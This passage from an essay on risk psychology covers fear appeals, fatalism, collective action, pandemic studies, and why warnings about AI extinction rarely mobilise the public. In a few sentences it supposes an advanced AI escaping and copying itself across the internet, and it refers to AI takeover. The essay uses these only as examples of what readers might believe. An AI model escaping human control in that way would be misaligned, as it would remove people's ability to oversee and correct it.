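The same lack of control can also stop people from acting. A passenger in a speeding car is often more frightened than the driver, partly because he can't reach the brake. He may beg the driver to slow down, which resembles Ruth's support for safety standards. If the driver ignores him, he may give up and close his eyes.

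### Dealing with the danger or dealing with the fear

To explain why some frightening messages fail, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). The model builds on earlier work by the psychologist Howard Leventhal and describes how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them.

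1. The reader judges the threat. She considers her susceptibility (how likely the harm is to happen to her) and its severity (how bad it would be).
2. If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the message.
3. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges the remedy. She considers her self-efficacy and the response efficacy of the recommended action.
4. If she thinks the action would work and that she could take it, she deals with the danger by taking it.
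5. If she doubts either, she deals with the fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

*Managing Fear* applies the model to a campaign that encouraged women in rural Bangladesh to have free breast cancer screening at a local clinic. A woman who thinks she is not at risk will ignore the campaign. If she feels at risk and believes that she can reach the clinic and that early treatment works, she will go. If she feels just as much at risk but believes that cancer always kills, she may stop listening when the subject comes up.

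According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three such defences in 1953, long before Witte. People stop paying attention, become hostile to the person giving the warning, or forget the message and play down the threat. After a frightening documentary about AI, Ruth might make herself feel better, but no safer, by checking her phone, deciding that the experts are only trying to sell books, or remembering that people also panicked about the millennium bug.

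Witte thought that people accept a message when they judge the threat to be serious and the remedy to be good, but that fear itself leads them to reject it. So a message that convinces people they are in danger could still fail because it frightens them too much.

#### Distance as a defence

Fearful people can also make a danger feel further away. ORAU's short guide, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, explains that people who can do nothing about a risk may distance themselves from it emotionally. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found some evidence of this in interviews and focus groups about climate change, where people associated shocking images with a problem distant in time and space.

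This complicates the distance hypothesis. Ruth may feel powerless because she has never pictured an AI disaster in her own town, or she may avoid picturing one because she feels powerless. In the second case, a vivid story about her town would make her picture the disaster without giving her anything to do about it, and she would probably find another way to avoid thinking about it. Both explanations fit surveys in which people who feel far from a danger do less about it.

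#### An example with invented scores

In this made-up example, three people read the same article about extinction risk from AI, which asks them to write to their representatives in support of compulsory testing. Each person rates susceptibility, severity, self-efficacy and response efficacy from 1 to 5. The threat score is the average of the first two ratings, and the efficacy score is the average of the last two.

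| Reader | Susceptibility | Severity | Self-efficacy | Response efficacy | Threat | Efficacy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, who thinks of AI as a homework tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Ignores the article |
| Ruth | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Deals with the fear |
| Priya, who once helped to save a library | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Deals with the danger |

Ruth and Priya are equally afraid, but Ruth's efficacy score is 2 points below her threat score, while Priya's is half a point above. Suppose that people act when efficacy is at least as high as threat. A film that convinced Ruth she was certain to be affected would raise her threat score to 5 and widen the gap to 2.5 points. A template letter that raised her self-efficacy to 5 would instead narrow the gap from 2 points to 1, which is not enough for her to act. Good evidence that testing catches dangerous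 models might raise her response efficacy to 5, which on its own would leave a gap of half a point. The letter and the evidence together would raise her efficacy above her threat score, so she would write.

The example also shows a problem with averaging the two scores. If Ruth scored 5 for self-efficacy and 1 for response efficacy, her average would be 3, the same as Dan's. But being able to write a letter doesn't give her a reason to write one she considers useless. Multiplying the scores would make more sense, because a very low score on either would keep the result low.

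In Witte's model, people switch from dealing with the danger to dealing with the fear once the threat outweighs the remedy. A more serious problem with the model is that researchers rarely know in advance where that point lies, so they can attribute a frightening message's success to high efficacy or its failure to low efficacy after the fact. To test the model properly, they have to vary threat and efficacy separately and compare what people do.

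### Do frightening messages backfire?

Researchers disagree about how much harm a frightening message does when it offers no remedy. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Each changed behaviour only when the other was high. When efficacy was low, greater threat seemed to make people behave slightly worse, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. They concluded that campaigners should use threats only if a pilot study shows that their material raises efficacy.

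Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled a much broader set of results, covering 248 samples with 27,372 people and counting effects on attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 SD. They were about twice as effective with a statement about efficacy, but still worked without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition under which fear appeals backfired on average.

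In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined which kind of efficacy information helps. Across 158 comparisons, which measured only intentions and behaviour, fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works. Telling people that they are able to take the action made no clear difference.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect in the more favourable case (SD) | Effect in the less favourable case (SD) |
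|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments on behaviour | 0.31 when efficacy was high | No positive effect when efficacy was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, including attitudes | 0.43 with an efficacy statement | 0.21 without one |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour | 0.35 when the message said the action works | 0.18 when the message didn't mention this |

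The two larger analyses are not independent, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one reused 54% of the earlier one's sample. Both analyses also compared messages across different experiments, so the messages with efficacy statements may have been better in other ways.

#### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from what "without efficacy" means. When a message doesn't mention a remedy, people rely on what they already believe. Someone who reads that a rusty nail can cause tetanus already knows that doctors have a vaccine and that she can get one, so she has high efficacy even if the leaflet doesn't mention the vaccine. Ruth has no such knowledge about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues' estimate of 0.21 is therefore probably too high for a warning about AI that offers no remedy.

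Some experiments did tell people that the remedy was difficult or ineffective. Bigsby and Albarracín found 10 comparisons in which the message described the action as difficult, and the average effect was 0.09 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. In 17 comparisons, including 8 of those 10, the message cast doubt on whether the action worked, and the average effect was 0.23 SD. These messages didn't backfire on average, but Bigsby and Albarracín warn that there were too few of them to support firm conclusions.

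An average can also hide large differences. In an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, threat had no effect on 277 people when efficacy was low (−0.01 SD) and a large effect on 278 others when it was high (0.81 SD). Smalec and Klingle found an apparent backfire of 0.60 SD when a message about bulimia made getting help sound difficult, but with only 22 people in that comparison, this could easily be chance.

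In a 2018 exchange about cigarette warnings, researchers on both sides agreed that threats have small effects at best on people who doubt they can do anything effective about the danger, unless something also reduces that doubt. They disagreed about whether such threats do harm. Campaigners can act on the agreement without settling the dispute, because an ineffective warning wastes money even if it does no harm.

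#### What this implies for warnings about AI

Most of this research concerns threats that people can avoid by their own efforts, such as giving up smoking. About 80% of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. The 11 comparisons on the environment or society, which are closer to AI, had an average effect of only 0.06 SD, compared with 0.55 SD for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated a larger effect for environmental and social topics, 0.24 SD, perhaps because they also counted changes in attitudes.

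There is also little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and the frightening flipchart it tested made no difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages stressing that the danger could happen to the reader did change behaviour, though the estimate had a wide margin of error.

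Believing a warning is not enough to make people act either. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment in which about 370 people read articles about the pandemic that were either more or less threatening. The more threatening article made Covid seem slightly more dangerous, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but did not make people more willing to take precautions. The experiment was a poor test of Witte's model, because the text meant to raise perceived efficacy did not convince people that the precautions worked.

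Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43 SD) as when they recommended something people have to keep doing (0.21 SD). This is encouraging for AI campaigns that ask for a one-time action, such as signing a petition. Highly frightening messages also worked no better than moderately frightening ones in 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, so a campaign doesn't need to be as frightening as possible.

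Studies of political action on climate change have produced mixed results on whether negative messages mobilise people. *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* (2022) reviews two sets of experiments with real emails. In one set, positive emails about clean energy persuaded more people to sign a petition or join an organisation. In the other, negative emails from an environmental group persuaded more of its supporters to sign in all five experiments. The paper also reports a new study of 308 Canadian environmentalists. Its hypothesis was that they would respond better to negative messages too, since committed people should already feel able to act. Instead, negative messages could be less mobilising, even when an effective action followed. An alarming message can evidently work on some campaigners and fail on others, so a theory tested mainly on health can't settle how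 people will respond to a warning about AI.

### When doing nothing makes sense

Ruth might also accept the danger without getting defensive, think about it calmly and conclude that writing to her representative isn't worth an hour of her time. Two classic books explain why that conclusion can be reasonable.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson made a similar argument about the free-rider problem. A law that makes everybody safer protects people whether or not they campaigned for it. Each person therefore does best by letting others campaign, and a large group may achieve nothing even if all its members want the same thing. Olson thought small groups with a lot at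 stake had an advantage. This works against AI safety, because a handful of AI companies can each gain billions from weaker rules, while the benefits of stronger rules are spread over hundreds of millions of people.

#### The arithmetic of one letter

Suppose that compulsory testing would cut each American's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point. If Ruth values avoiding her own death at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use to assess safety rules, the law is worth $100,000 to her. If her letter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding whether the law passes, its expected value to her is one cent. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the time it takes to write the letter is worth far more to her than that.

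Now suppose that Ruth cares a little about other people. Let *p* be the chance that her letter is decisive, *B* the value of the law to each person, *N* the number of other people it protects and *w* the weight she gives a stranger's welfare compared with her own. Then

expected value of the letter = *p* × *B* × (1 + *w* × *N*).

The table uses 340 million for *N*, roughly the population of the United States, and these invented values for the rest.

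| How much Ruth cares about each stranger | If her chance is 1 in 10 million | If her chance is 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 cent | A hundredth of a cent |
| A thousandth as much as herself | $3,400 | $34 |

If Ruth is selfish, she should stay at home whichever chance she has, but if she is slightly generous, she should write the letter even if her chance is only one in a billion. The economist Aaron Edlin, with Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, made the same argument about voting. In a large population, each person's influence is tiny, but a good law helps a great many people.

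So one person's small chance of making a difference does not by itself make action pointless. The result also depends on *B*, and if the law would not reduce the risk, the whole product is zero, however generous Ruth is. She may reasonably doubt that testing would work, and finding out could take her 20 hours. Downs's argument applies to that research as well as to voting.

Fatalism can be reasonable, since someone who thinks disaster is inevitable will see no value in any law meant to prevent it. An experiment early in the pandemic found signs of fatalism in response to a danger that seemed hard to avoid.

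#### Telling fear from arithmetic

Self-interest alone can't explain why people act, because well over half of eligible Americans voted in recent presidential elections, though each had almost no chance of deciding the result. Some vote out of duty, habit or loyalty, and the same motives could lead Ruth to write.

The two accounts predict different beliefs. If Ruth is dealing with her fear, she should come to think that AI is less dangerous, or stop reading about it. If she has decided that acting isn't worth the effort, she should still think that AI is dangerous and favor any law she can support easily. American polls fit the second account better, since most people are concerned about human survival and back independent standards, yet few appear to have acted. But some of those with little or no concern may have talked themselves out of being afraid, and a single poll can't identify them.

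The remedies differ too. If Ruth is avoiding her fear, a campaigner should show her something she can do and explain why it would work. If she has calculated that her letter isn't worth an hour, encouragement won't help much, because her doubts about her own influence are largely correct. It would be better to reduce the time it takes to a minute, or to ask her to write when a committee is divided and her letter is more likely to make a difference. Olson's solution was to offer benefits that only participants receive. A trade union can give its members legal advice, and a local group can offer friends and a good evening out.

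An organisation can also pool many small contributions. Ruth can't become an expert on AI testing, but 50,000 people paying $10 a year could employ several experts and a lobbyist. She would need to trust the organisation, but that is easier than learning to evaluate the policy herself.

### Leaving the problem to the government

People may also avoid information about a subject because it makes them feel dependent on others. In a 2012 paper reporting five studies on the economy, energy and the environment, the psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay proposed that people who don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government, come to trust it more so that they can feel safe, and then avoid information that might weaken that trust.

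In one experiment, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complicated description of the economy. Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy and were less interested in learning about it. In another study, people who felt ignorant about oil supplies became even more reluctant to learn when they thought a shortage was close. Making a danger seem closer in time could therefore lead people who find it confusing to avoid learning about it, which is the opposite of what the distance hypothesis predicts.

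AI is as complicated as any of these issues, so the first part of the chain seems likely to apply to it. The part about trust fits less well, since most British adults distrust their government's ability to control AI. People could instead depend on scientists, or on a vague belief that somebody must be handling the problem, but Shepherd and Kay did not test either possibility. Unlike Downs's rationally ignorant voter, who would happily learn about AI if it took no effort, Shepherd and Kay's participants would still avoid the subject because learning about it might upset them.

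Shepherd and Kay suggested explaining issues in simple terms and avoiding doom-laden messages. Simple explanations are a good way to deal with the complexity of AI, but doom-laden messages are harder to avoid because campaigners can't describe extinction honestly without alarming people.

### When helping a little feels useless

Even people who know how to help may feel that it isn't worth it because they can't solve the whole problem. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga studied this in a 2015 paper on what they called pseudoinefficacy, a false sense of being ineffective. They asked people to consider helping a child in need and showed some of them other children they could not help. Those who saw the other children felt less good about helping the first one, although their help would do that child just as much good.

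People could make the same mistake about AI. If a testing law would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, Ruth may concentrate on the remaining 9% and feel that the law achieves little. Yet it would reduce the risk to everyone alive by one percentage point, an enormous benefit. A cut from 2% to 1% would do just as much good, but supporting it would probably feel more satisfying because it would halve the danger.

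The analogy is limited because the participants could help an identifiable child, while a law only reduces the probability of harm, and nobody would ever know whether it had saved them. The main result was also about how people felt about helping, and people can act without feeling good about it. Still, campaigners can avoid adding to the problem by explaining what one measure would achieve before listing the dangers it would not address.

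### What gets people to act together

Most of these explanations start with an individual weighing a danger, while research on protest starts with groups. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results on why people take part in collective action, such as demonstrations and petitions. Three factors predicted participation about equally well, each with a correlation of around 0.35.

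- Perceived injustice, which predicted action better when people felt angry about it than when they merely judged something to be unfair.
- Collective efficacy.
- Identification with the group, especially a politicised group such as a movement or union.

Van Zomeren and colleagues argued that group identity strengthens both people's feelings about the group's grievances and their belief in what it can do. This helps to explain behaviour that puzzled Olson. Someone who thinks of herself as a trade unionist may join a strike because that is what trade unionists do, without asking whether her presence will change the result.

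Fear is not one of the three predictors, which may be one reason frightening Ruth about AI does so little. She might do more if she were angry that a few companies are risking her life without her consent, saw herself as part of a movement and believed the movement could win. If she joined, her new friends and loyalties would also give her reasons to act that didn't depend on her personal chance of changing the law.

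But much of the evidence is correlational, and activists may become angrier and more loyal to their group after they join. Many of the studies concerned groups with a grievance against somebody else, such as workers in dispute with an employer. Extinction would kill the staff of AI companies along with everyone else, so it creates no obvious group of victims to identify with. People might identify with existing groups instead. Ruth already belongs to a school, a profession and perhaps a union, and she would probably find it easier to act on AI with colleagues she knows than as a member of the human race.

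## What did the pandemic show about distance and fatalism?

The pandemic offers some support for both distance and fatalism as explanations of indifference. In early 2020, people who expected to catch Covid-19 took more precautions than people who didn't, and Americans became more supportive of social distancing when researchers helped them see how fast cases were growing. But people who thought the virus spread very easily were slightly less willing to take precautions. The virus arrived within weeks, so no campaign was needed to bring the danger closer.

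### How close did the virus feel?

The United States reported its first case in January 2020, and by 17 March every state had at least one. *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour* (Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey of 1,591 Americans taken between 11 March, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 16 March.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants put their own chance of catching the virus at 43 on average. They thought the average person in their neighbourhood or state was more likely to catch it, and the average American even more likely. Psychologists call this optimism bias. The participants were young, with a median age of 30, but age explained only 0.5% of the variation in the bias. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues, 2021)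 similarly found that people in Britain, the United States and Germany thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus or pass it on, though not less likely to have severe symptoms.

The feeling of distance shrank quickly. When Wise and colleagues questioned 375 of the first day's participants again about five days later, the participants gave higher estimates of the chance of infection, with a slightly larger rise for themselves than for other people. Between the two surveys, the country's public health agency had advised against gatherings of 50 or more.

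People who thought they were likely to catch the virus also reported staying at home and washing their hands more. This belief predicted both precautions better than any other belief about risk in the survey. The distance hypothesis predicts this pattern, but people who followed the news closely may have both felt more at risk and known better what to do.

The link between perceived risk and precautions also held outside America. Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world*, surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April. They combined worry, expected infection and seriousness into one score for perceived risk, which averaged between 4.8 and 5.5 out of 7 in every country. People with higher scores reported more handwashing, mask-wearing and distancing in all ten. The overall correlation was 0.28, so perceived risk accounted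 for about 8% of the variation in precautions. The true effect could be larger, because taking precautions may make people feel safer and so hide part of it.

### Which distance mattered?

Blauza, Heuckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological distance towards COVID-19*, measured all four distances among 395 people in Germany in July 2020. Those who thought the pandemic was unlikely to affect them were less likely to have installed the government's contact-tracing app. The other three distances did not predict who had installed it.

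This is the reverse of the climate experiment on Republicans, in which social closeness mattered and likelihood generally didn't. But the German survey was a weak test of the other distances. Its statements about time concerned how long the pandemic would keep affecting people, not how soon it would start. Its statements about social distance did not consistently measure one thing. Their reliability was 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Blauza and colleagues also recruited participants through social media, and 83% of the participants had qualified for university.

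### Did concrete information make people more careful?

In *Closing the Gap*, Williams, Rauwolf and colleagues (2024) at Bangor University tested whether a more concrete picture of the virus would make people more cautious. They ran the study in April and May 2021, after months of restrictions. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as one in which a friend at a newly reopened gym suggests working out together. They rated from 1 to 7 how risky each one was and how willing they would be to take the risk.

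People were more willing to take risks with friends and family than with strangers, and the gap was widest in the riskiest scenarios, at 0.94 points. Social closeness therefore made people less careful, because their friends felt close and the virus didn't. Appeals to think of family can also make people less careful. For example, Ruth's love for her mother gives her a reason to visit as well as a reason to avoid infecting her.

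In the second part, 88 people read a short text about how the virus passes between people and how masks and ventilation affect this, and some of them also saw pictures. A control group of 48 read only a message that they were halfway through. Everyone then rated eight new scenarios. The people who had read about transmission were 0.48 SD less willing to take risks than the control group.

However, the text did not make its readers more cautious than before. Their willingness stayed level while the control group's rose from 4.20 to 4.55. Perhaps the second set of scenarios was more tempting and the text offset this, which would still be an effect. But the experiment can't show that concreteness was responsible. The control group read nothing about the virus, so the text may have worked by informing or frightening people. An equally long but abstract text about transmission would have been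 a better comparison. The pictures made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against vividness being the cause.

### How doubling hides a danger

People can also misjudge how soon a danger will arrive because they misunderstand how it grows. *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020) reports that new infections in the United States were more than doubling every three days in the week of 10 to 16 March 2020. Growth like this is exponential, meaning that the number multiplies by the same factor in each period. Most people expect something closer to linear growth, in which the same amount is added each time, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias.

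Suppose a country has 25,000 confirmed cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March. A person who thinks linearly expects another 25,000 cases every three days. A person who thinks exponentially expects the number to keep doubling every three days, reaching 50,000 × 2^(*t*/3) cases *t* days after 25 March.

| Date | Adding 25,000 every three days | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 50,000 | 50,000 |
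| 28 March | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 March | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 April | 125,000 | 400,000 |
| 6 April | 150,000 | 800,000 |
| 9 April | 175,000 | 1,600,000 |

The two forecasts differ by only 25,000 after three days but by more than 1.4 million after fifteen. The error also makes the danger seem further away in time. The linear thinker expects a million cases in almost four months, while at a constant doubling rate they are 13 days away. (The starting figures are close to the real American ones, but the real count on 9 April was under half a million. Growth had slowed, partly because people stayed at home.)

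Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March. In the first, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. So they knew there were many cases, but not how recently most had appeared. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

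The other two studies tried to correct the mistake. In one, half the participants first read a short warning that many people imagine steady growth when cases are actually doubling every three days. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead, half in one go and half in steps of three days. Forecasts made in steps were nearly three times as high (173% higher). In both studies, participants who had read the warning or worked in steps were more supportive of social distancing. Lammers and colleagues reported that these differences were statistically significant (P = 0.019 and P = 0.024) but did not report how large they were.

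In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the forecasting study in November 2020 with 124 German students. Students who had help gave forecasts 142% higher than the others, similar to the gain in the original study. They also showed more support for limits on social contact, but not clearly more for compulsory masks, closing restaurants or part-remote schooling. One clear result out of four is weak evidence, although a sample this small could easily have missed real effects on the other three measures. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspected that 10% to 15% of the participants in the American forecasting study had clicked at random or not read the question, which would have raised the average estimates.

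The effect on forecasts therefore looks solid, and the effect on policy support looks real, though its size is unknown. It isn't clear that closeness in time was responsible, since the corrected forecasts made the epidemic look larger as well as closer.

### The fatalism experiment

Akesson and colleagues found the strongest evidence that people may not bother to avoid a danger that seems too big. They ran their experiment from 26 to 29 March 2020 with 3,610 people, 1,859 in the United States and 1,751 in Britain. They published it as a working paper that year and in a journal in 2022.

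The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One read that a person with the virus typically infects two others, and another read that the number is five. Both figures came from real studies, which disagreed at the time, so they did not have to lie. A diagram showed how far the virus would spread after being passed on three times. The control group read nothing.

Everyone then estimated how many people one carrier infects, from 0 to 100. They also said how likely they would be to wash their hands frequently, work from home and avoid people in high-risk groups if the outbreak were still going on in either a week or two months.

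At first, people greatly overestimated how contagious and deadly the virus was. On average, they thought one carrier would infect 28 others, when expert estimates ranged from one to six. They also thought about 11% of those infected would die, compared with an official American estimate of 1.8% to 3.4%. The texts lowered the first estimate, but not by much. It averaged 29 in the control group, 26 among people told that a carrier would infect five others, and 21 among people told two.

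To measure how beliefs affected behaviour, Akesson and colleagues compared only the two groups that had read a figure, because reading about infection might itself remind people to be careful. They then estimated the effect of the part of people's beliefs that the random assignment had changed. This keeps the estimate from being distorted by anxious people, who may both exaggerate the risk and take more precautions.

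Participants became about 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid people in high-risk groups for each extra person they thought a carrier would infect. They also became 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands frequently, though this effect was clear only for two months ahead. There was no clear effect on working from home. The two groups' average beliefs differed by about five people, so reading "five" instead of "two" lowered willingness to avoid high-risk people by roughly 2.5 points and willingness to wash hands frequently by roughly 1.3.

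These effects are small, and Akesson and colleagues called them surprisingly large only because the beliefs were so inaccurate. They estimated that if Americans' average belief rose by eight people, the resulting drop in handwashing alone would cost $3.7 billion in lost lives. That figure holds only if people do what they said they would.

#### Why more danger can mean less caution

Akesson and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people take a precaution because of the difference it makes, and that a very infectious virus can shrink that difference. If Ruth thinks she will catch the virus at the supermarket anyway, she gains little by cancelling dinner with friends. This explanation doesn't depend on fear or denial.

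In their model, *p* is the chance that a person catches the virus even if she is careful, and *q* is the chance that she would catch it from socialising. If the two risks are independent, socialising raises her total chance of infection by *q* × (1 − *p*). The table uses invented numbers.

| How infectious Ruth thinks the virus is | Chance if careful (*p*) | Chance from socialising (*q*) | Total chance if she socialises | What being careful saves |
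|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly | 10% | 30% | 37% | 27 points |
| Very | 40% | 60% | 76% | 36 points |
| Extremely | 80% | 90% | 98% | 18 points |

Ruth has more reason to stay at home when the virus is very infectious than when it is mildly or extremely infectious. So the model predicts that alarm makes people more careful up to a point and less careful beyond it. That point depends on how quickly *p* and *q* rise. If they rise at the same rate, fatalism is possible only when a person thinks she has at least a 75% chance of infection if she socialises. If the risk to careful people rises faster, fatalism can set in at a lower chance.

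The model also applies to risks to other people. Someone who believes her grandfather will catch the virus from his carers whatever she does has less reason to stay away from him.

#### How strong is the evidence for fatalism?

The effect remained after several checks, including dropping people who had rushed through the survey. But people reported only what they intended to do, and about three quarters of them were under 45. Akesson and colleagues also inferred fatalism from the pattern of answers, without asking people whether they thought precautions would work. People who believed the virus was more infectious also became less optimistic about their future, which is consistent with fatalism, but fear could have the same result. Someone frightened by a higher number might play down the need for precautions to feel better, as Witte's model predicts.

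Both texts in the experiment lowered people's estimates compared with the control group, so saying that it scared people into giving up is another common misreading. The experiment shows that when beliefs are already extreme, correcting them further makes people a little more willing to act, but it does not show how a warning affects people who have barely thought about a danger.

*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives reasons why the virus encouraged fatalism: the particles are invisible, people without symptoms can spread them, and those who fall ill often don't know where they caught the disease. *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors*, a survey of about 800 South Koreans, treated fatalism as a reaction to fear. Perceived severity and self-efficacy were both associated with fatalism, but all the factors in the analysis together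 explained only 3% of the variation. Either fatalism mostly comes from something else, such as temperament or religion, or the survey measured it badly.

### Why did one warning help and another hurt?

Lammers and colleagues found that a more alarming picture of the epidemic raised support for social distancing, while Akesson and colleagues found that it made people less willing to take precautions. Both studied the public in late March 2020, but the studies differed in at least three ways that could explain their apparently contradictory results.

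- **What the number implied.** A forecast of 1.6 million cases shows what will happen if nobody acts, which makes acting look more valuable. A higher infection rate also suggests that people will catch the virus even if they do act.
- **What people had to do.** Lammers and colleagues measured policy support, while Akesson and colleagues measured personal intentions. Ruth can think that her own caution is futile and still want a lockdown, because a rule that everybody follows lowers the risk at the supermarket too.
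- **Where people started.** People underestimated how fast cases were growing and overestimated how many people each carrier infected. More alarm corrected the first mistake but would have worsened the second.

Despite the second difference, fatalism may also weaken support for policy. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* cites an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which people with more fatalistic beliefs had weaker intentions to support measures against the virus. Someone who thinks everyone will eventually catch the virus may see both masks and lockdowns as pointless.

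### What transfers to AI?

In 2020 a frightened person could protect herself the same day. Before there were treatments, governments were "relying on people changing their behaviour", as the psychologist Sander van der Linden said in the University of Cambridge's *UK public most concerned about coronavirus*. Washing her hands protected Ruth as well as her neighbours, so even a selfish person had a reason to do it. Her main options against extinction from AI are political, where the free-rider problem applies. Perceived risk accounted for only about 8% of the variation in precautions when those precautions were easy and partly selfish, and it would probably account for less of the variation in letters to Congress.

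Feedback was also fast during the pandemic. People could follow case numbers daily and see within weeks whether staying at home was slowing the spread. Some also learned from experience. In the ten-country survey, people who had had the virus, or thought they had, perceived more risk than others by 0.39 SD. With AI, nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and if a testing law prevented a catastrophe, voters would not see what it had prevented. Any feedback would have to come from smaller AI accidents.

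Governments also told people exactly what to do, down to the number of guests they could have, which solved much of the self-efficacy problem. No government tells citizens to do anything about extinction risk from AI, so a campaign has to give the instructions itself, naming a specific bill and representative.

In the ten-country survey, people who felt that their own actions made a difference saw more risk, while people who thought their country's actions made a difference saw less. These are correlations, and Dryhurst and colleagues related these beliefs only to perceived risk, not to precautions. But the second finding makes sense, because people have less to worry about when their government has a danger under control. Telling Ruth that AI regulation is going well might therefore reassure her enough that she doesn't act. It would be better to tell her that regulation would work *if* it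 passed.

The fatalism model's logic transfers to AI better than the pandemic setting does, because it depends on how much difference an action makes, not on the kind of danger. Suppose Ruth reads that an advanced AI could copy itself across the internet within hours of escaping. She may conclude that disaster is more likely, and also that a law requiring companies to keep an off switch would be useless. But the claim gives her a stronger reason to support a ban on building such a system. A warning can therefore raise support for one measure and lower it for another. Researchers who asked only about "AI regulation" in an experiment would average the two effects and might find nothing.

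Exponential growth bias could matter too. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person one day, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. After two years it could complete tasks of 64 days. Someone who assumed it grew by one day every four months would expect seven, and would underestimate how soon AI could do a whole job, as Americans underestimated how soon hospitals would fill.

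Helping her work out the next two years herself might succeed where Menon and Zhang's dates for job losses failed. Menon and Zhang gave people a date to believe or disbelieve, while Lammers and colleagues let people reach the number in steps. But the comparison with the virus is weak in one respect, because twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many sick people, whereas an AI that can work unaided for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. For the forecast to make her fear extinction, she would also need to believe that such a system might escape human control.

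## Which AI harms move people to act?

Two studies have compared several AI harms, and extinction came last in both. Messages about jobs and children did best in an American test, and environmental harms did best in a British trial. But extinction messages still make people more concerned about extinction. And someone who campaigns about jobs or electricity bills may never ask for anything that would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

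### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues note that AI scientists and company leaders have warned since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and that no mass movement has followed. They attribute this to three features of human psychology.

- Reminders of death make people anxious, so people defend themselves by playing the message down or rejecting it.
- People misjudge exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
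- Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people can't connect the danger to anything in their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of experts, but even then they were rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. His death seems to have led more people to look for information about regulation than any warning about human extinction did. But searching for information takes much less commitment than campaigning, and they concede that search data fluctuate with the news.

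They also concede that they inferred the three barriers from research on other subjects, and that nobody had tested them on AI.

#### Do reminders of death put people off?

The first barrier comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people reminded of death protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and their group. If this is right, telling Ruth that AI could kill everyone might make her hold on more tightly to whatever she already thought about technology.

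The first step, in which reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, has held up. *Registered Replication Report* (2025) describes how 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people in a repeat of an earlier experiment. They found the effect, especially when they measured the thoughts straight away.

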